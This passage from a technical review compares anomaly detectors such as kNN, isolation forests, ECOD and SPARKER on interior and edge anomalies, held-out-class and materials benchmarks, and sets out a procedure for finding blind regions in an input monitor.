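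The reverse happened on four datasets, including musk, where the isolation forest scored 1.000 and kNN 0.756. Neither pair of detectors had such a clear lead on the other 27. This is a crude way to look for interior anomalies, but it suggests that they determine the outcome on a minority of these datasets.

The averages may also understate how well kNN would work as a monitor. The researchers again scored the detectors on the same data they had fitted them to, which hurts kNN and LOF whenever anomalies come in groups, as they do in the mammography data. The isolation forest's small lead might disappear if the detectors were fitted to data without anomalies, but this comparison can't show whether it would.

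Rankings also change with the choice of datasets. ECOD had the highest average of 12 detectors in the paper that introduced it, but tied for tenth of 13 in this comparison.

Gopalakrishnan (2026) tested SilIF, a modified isolation forest, on payment fraud. SilIF keeps an input's path length in each tree as well as the average, groups inputs with similar patterns of path lengths, and raises the score of any input that fits its group poorly. In principle, this could detect an input that falls in a gap between training points. In the earlier example with six training points, the unseen 6 follows the same path as 2 in some trees and the same path as 10 in others, so its pattern should match neither.

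On about 577,000 real transactions, SilIF raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.126 to 0.134. Simply scoring each transaction by its distance to the nearest cluster centre gave 0.145. On simulated transactions, SilIF lowered the area from 0.014 to 0.009. Nobody knows where the frauds lie in either dataset, so the results don't show whether SilIF helps detect anomalies in gaps within the data.

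### An empty middle and a crowded cluster

Grosso and colleagues put anomalies in known places and fitted the standard detectors to clean data, which makes their experiment more relevant to a monitor. The normal data form four round clusters, each with a standard deviation of 2, at the corners of a square with sides of 16. One set of anomalies lies in the empty middle of the square, and another lies inside the bottom-left cluster.

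The detectors were trained on 20,000 normal points. Each test batch had about 4,000 normal inputs, plus about four anomalies in the empty middle or 40 in the cluster. The researchers measured recall on single inputs at a 5% false alarm rate. They also averaged the scores over each batch and measured how often batches with anomalies were flagged, using a threshold that flagged 5% of clean batches.

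| Detector | Recall, empty middle | Recall, inside cluster | Batches flagged, empty middle | Batches flagged, inside cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kNN | 100% | 5% | 76% | 8% |
| Isolation forest | 100% | 0% | 11% | 9% |
| ECOD | 0% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| SPARKER | 67% | 20% | 50% | 27% |

The isolation forest found every anomaly in the square's empty middle, although it does worse than chance in the middle of the ring. The square's middle is a gap in each coordinate separately, so one vertical and one horizontal cut can put it in a region with only one cluster, outside that cluster's range in both coordinates. A few more cuts then isolate it. The ring's centre isn't in a gap in either coordinate, because there are training points directly above, below, left and right of it. Interior anomalies are therefore not always hard for an isolation forest, and a developer can look for the easier kind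 by plotting each feature. ECOD missed the anomalies in the square's middle because neither coordinate is in a tail there.

The forest did well on single inputs but not on batches. Its scores lie between 0 and 1, so four anomalies can change the average of 4,000 scores by at most 0.001. A kNN distance has no upper limit, so a few distant inputs can raise the average noticeably. Counting the forest's flags instead of averaging its scores wouldn't help either. At a 5% false alarm rate, a clean batch produces about 200 flags, give or take 14, so four more would be hard to notice.

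SPARKER, the method that Grosso and colleagues propose, looks for unusual concentrations. It compares a batch with a clean reference set by fitting a few bell-shaped bumps to the function

f(x) = log[n_batch(x) / n_ref(x)]

where the two n's are the densities of the batch and the reference set, scaled to the same expected number of points. The function is zero where they match and positive where the batch has too many points. The bumps start wide, so that they can search the whole space, and then narrow. They also compete, which discourages them from all settling in the same place.

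Inside the cluster, SPARKER caught only 20% of the anomalies, but the other detectors caught 5% or less. At their densest point, the 40 anomalies raise the local density by about 44%. A detector given the exact densities with and without the anomalies could flag a circle around that point and catch more than 90% of them at the same false alarm rate. So the anomalies are detectable in principle, but 40 points give SPARKER little data to learn where they are. SPARKER also needs a batch that contains the anomalies, so it can't replace a monitor that has to evaluate the first strange input.

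The same approach worked better in one test on images. Grosso and colleagues mixed pictures of striped textures into ImageNet photographs and looked for them using the output of an image classifier, which tends to be confident about such textures. When 1% of the images were striped, SPARKER flagged 46% of batches, while methods designed to find unfamiliar inputs flagged fewer than 20%.

Averaging kNN distances can also miss a shift that moves inputs closer to the training data. When the researchers reduced one cluster's standard deviation from 2 to 1.8, kNN flagged none of the batches because the average distance fell. A drift monitor that uses distances should therefore raise an alarm when the average is unusually low as well as when it is unusually high.

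### Held-out classes that overlap the rest

A common test on real data treats one class as the anomaly. For example, a developer trains a detector on nine classes of images and checks whether it flags images from the tenth. In *Testing the Test*, Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) showed that the result can depend more on which class is left out than on the detector.

One comparison held out each class in turn from three ten-class datasets and tested kNN, an isolation forest and LOF on both raw pixels and the compressed codes from a variational autoencoder trained on the normal images. With ten held-out classes and three detectors, there are 30 AUROCs for each dataset and type of input. A result is called inverted if its AUROC is below 0.5.

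To measure overlap, they took each image's k nearest neighbours and calculated the share that belonged to other classes:

leakage(i) = (1/k) × (number of neighbours j with yⱼ ≠ yᵢ)

Here y is the class label. The average leakage is 0 when classes are perfectly separated and about 0.9 when ten equally common classes are mixed at random.

| Dataset | Input | Average leakage | Inverted results | Results within 0.05 of chance |
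|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Pixels | 0.24 | 3% | 7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Codes | 0.23 | 23% | 23% |
| CIFAR-10 | Pixels | 0.76 | 43% | 13% |
| CIFAR-10 | Codes | 0.79 | 50% | 3% |
| Imagenette | Pixels | 0.78 | 43% | 43% |
| Imagenette | Codes | 0.84 | 50% | 33% |

With pixels, one result in 30 was inverted for Fashion-MNIST's pictures of clothing, compared with 13 in 30 for CIFAR-10's photographs. The two Fashion-MNIST rows have almost the same leakage but very different inversion rates, so leakage doesn't fully explain the inversions. Six rows are also a small sample for judging how well leakage predicts failure. The paper averages over the three detectors, so its summary doesn't show whether kNN did better than the isolation forest.

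Reversing the score would not help. Detection was well above chance for some CIFAR-10 classes and below it for others, so a reversal that improved detection of one class would worsen it for another. A developer who doesn't know which anomaly will appear can't know which direction to use.

An inverted AUROC can thus have two causes. The first is that the anomalies lie in an empty region surrounded by normal data, like the hole in the ring. An isolation forest or an ellipsoid can miss these anomalies, but kNN or a density estimate with a narrow bandwidth can find them. The second is that a held-out class overlaps the normal classes, so its images lie where normal images are common. Even a perfect density estimate would rate these images as normal, so the developer needs features that separate the two groups, or a batch large enough to show an excess of images in that region.

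Leakage can help to tell these cases apart. It will be low if a sizeable group of anomalies fills a hole, because most of their nearest neighbours will be other anomalies, and high if the anomalies are mixed with normal data. It is better to calculate leakage for the held-out group alone, because an average over all classes could hide a class that overlaps with normal data. Ascárate and colleagues used the average to check whether a benchmark was meaningful, so using leakage to locate holes is an inference.

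### A materials benchmark at chance level

*MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) tests whether detectors developed mainly for images also work in materials science. Its benchmark is unrelated to the language-model benchmark of the same name in the previous section. The models are graph neural networks, which represent a crystal as atoms joined by links and predict a property such as its stiffness.

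The researchers divided materials by composition or crystal structure, for instance into oxides and non-oxides. They trained each network on the larger group and used the smaller one as unfamiliar data. Five properties, four network designs and 15 ways of dividing the materials gave 264 usable tests.

All 15 detectors performed close to chance. The best, which compares the direction of an input's feature vector with that of its nearest training neighbour, averaged an AUROC of 0.531. LOF averaged 0.526, kNN with k = 20 0.512, and the isolation forest 0.502.

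To find out why, Yu and colleagues tested whether the features contain the information a detector would need. They trained simple classifiers on labelled features from both groups, as Li and colleagues had done for images.

| Property | AUROC, labelled classifier | AUROC, nearest direction |
|---|---|---|
| Refractive index | 0.599 | 0.569 |
| Shear modulus (resistance to twisting) | 0.600 | 0.560 |
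| Bulk modulus (resistance to compression) | 0.494 | 0.505 |
| Formation energy of perovskites | 0.500 | 0.502 |
| Vibration frequency | 0.499 | 0.506 |

For refractive index and shear modulus, the features contained some information that the detectors missed. In some of those tests, the labelled classifier separated the groups almost perfectly. For the other three properties, even the labelled classifier did no better than chance. Yu and colleagues blame the detectors for the failures on the first two properties and the networks for those on the other three. The evidence against the detectors is limited, because on average the labelled classifier beat the best of them by only 0.03 to 0.04.

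They suggest that a network can predict the bulk modulus from overall bond stiffness and density, so training does little to preserve details of composition. This would be an extreme form of the feature collapse described in the previous section. It is surprising that no trace of the differences remained, given that Yang and colleagues still found some signal in 38 of 40 tests on images, so the result should be checked independently.

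The benchmark also shows that materials labelled "unfamiliar" are not always harder for the network. In 111 of the 264 tests, the network's average error was no higher on the unfamiliar group than on the familiar one, so missing those materials would do little harm. In the other 153, the detectors tended to work better the more the error rose. For the best detector, a doubling of the error was associated with an increase of about 0.18 in AUROC, although this trend explained less than half of the variation between tests.

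### Testing a monitor for blind regions

These studies suggest a way to look for blind regions before deployment, though none tested the whole procedure. The developer first fits the monitor to clean data and sets its threshold on separate normal inputs. The developer then creates anomalies in places where the monitor might miss them.

A good first test is to divide the normal data into clusters, remove one, refit the monitor to the rest and check whether it flags the removed inputs. If a pump runs at 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 revolutions per minute, removing the data near 2,000 tests whether the monitor flags inputs in a gap between clusters, while removing the data near 3,000 tests whether it flags inputs beyond the edge of the remaining data. Developers should repeat this for each cluster and then fit the final monitor to all the data.

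Yu and colleagues held out whole clusters for two of their properties, and the Mahalanobis distance and kNN stayed within about 0.05 of chance. Researchers need to diagnose a poor result like this before blaming the detector. High leakage for the removed cluster means that it overlaps the rest of the data. If leakage is low, or too uncertain to interpret, a labelled classifier can check whether the features separate the cluster from the rest. If the classifier can't separate them, it is better to change the features than the detector.

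Held-out clusters only test gaps that real data once filled. To test other gaps, a developer can make synthetic probes. One way is to pick two normal points a and b from different clusters and create

x = λa + (1 − λ)b

with λ between 0 and 1. Every such probe lies inside the convex hull. The developer then discards any that land close to real data. With the pump, this produces readings between the usual speeds.

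The evidence for synthetic probes comes mostly from small examples. In *phepy*, Tyree, Rupp and colleagues (2025) built three tests whose right answers are easy to see. One has two groups of points along a line, and another has points along a wavy circle with nothing inside. The last has ten features, one of which is constant in the training data, and the detector should flag any input where that feature has a different value. The table gives the AUROC for each test.

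| Detector | Line | Wavy circle | Constant feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-class SVM | 0.796 | 0.650 | 0.479 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.999 | 0.637 | 0.455 |
| LOF | 0.827 | 0.999 | 0.558 |
| Gaussian process | 0.878 | 0.998 | 0.967 |

A Gaussian process is a model that estimates its own uncertainty, which typically grows with distance from the training data. Local outlier factor (LOF) was almost perfect on the circle but little better than chance on the constant feature, which a simple range check would catch. A probe test in two dimensions is therefore weak evidence of how a monitor with ten features will perform.

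Tyree and colleagues count the gap between the line's two groups as normal because they assume that the pattern along the line continues there. LOF scored lower partly because it did not clearly score that gap as normal. In data from a pump, a reading in such a gap might indicate a fault, so someone who knows the system has to decide whether a probe represents a real problem, a harmless new state or something that could never happen.

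Tyree and colleagues also used synthetic anomalies to train detectors, and had to deal with those that landed on normal data. They gave each one a weight:

w(x) = 1 − f_normal(x) / max(f_normal(x), f_synthetic(x))

The two f's are the densities of the normal and synthetic data, rescaled to be comparable. If the normal density is 0.3 and the synthetic density is 0.4 at some point, the weight is 0.25. The weight is zero wherever normal data are at least as dense as synthetic data. A developer could use the same weights to calculate recall on probes, but that would be a new use of the method.

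Probes made by averaging training points work poorly when the data has many features. In a round cluster with 100 features and a standard deviation of 1 in each feature, the midpoint of two training points is about 7 from each of them, while a new normal input is about 11 from its nearest training point. A rule that discards probes close to real data would therefore discard the midpoint, even though normal inputs almost never occur there. A developer can instead change a few chosen features at a time, or replace sensor readings with their averages to imitate a sensor failure.

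The results should include separate recall figures for edge and interior anomalies. Grosso and colleagues' experiment supports this, since ECOD caught every anomaly in the tails of their one-dimensional data but none in the empty middle of the square. A convex hull test can separate the two kinds when the data have few features, but with many features it would label nearly every anomaly as an edge anomaly. An alternative is to fit an ellipsoid to the data without a held-out cluster, then count that cluster as interior if the ellipsoid contains most of its points. No published study in this comparison uses that rule.

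The number of probes limits how precisely the test can measure the monitor's miss rate. If a monitor catches all of 300 independent probes, its miss rate on probes of that kind is below 1% with 95% confidence. That bound doesn't apply to gaps where the developer placed no probes. The probes also don't show how many real anomalies will fall in each region, so the developer can't predict recall in use by simply averaging the two recall figures.

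A kNN detector is a useful baseline for every part of the test. It did nearly as well as the best methods on ADBench, and it found the empty region in the middle of the data in Grosso and colleagues' experiment. The developer should put all features on comparable scales and try several values of k, such as the 5, 20, 100 and 200 used in that experiment. They should also set a separate threshold for each k, so that the detector's false alarm rate matches the monitor's.

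Comparing the monitor with a kNN detector is fair only if the test doesn't favour kNN by design. Discarding probes that lie close to training data leaves the ones kNN detects most easily, so its recall is almost guaranteed to be high, though a miss by the monitor is still informative. Held-out clusters allow a better comparison because nobody selected them by distance. If kNN flags a held-out cluster that the monitor accepts, the features contain enough information to detect it, and the developer can change the monitor's detector or run kNN alongside it.
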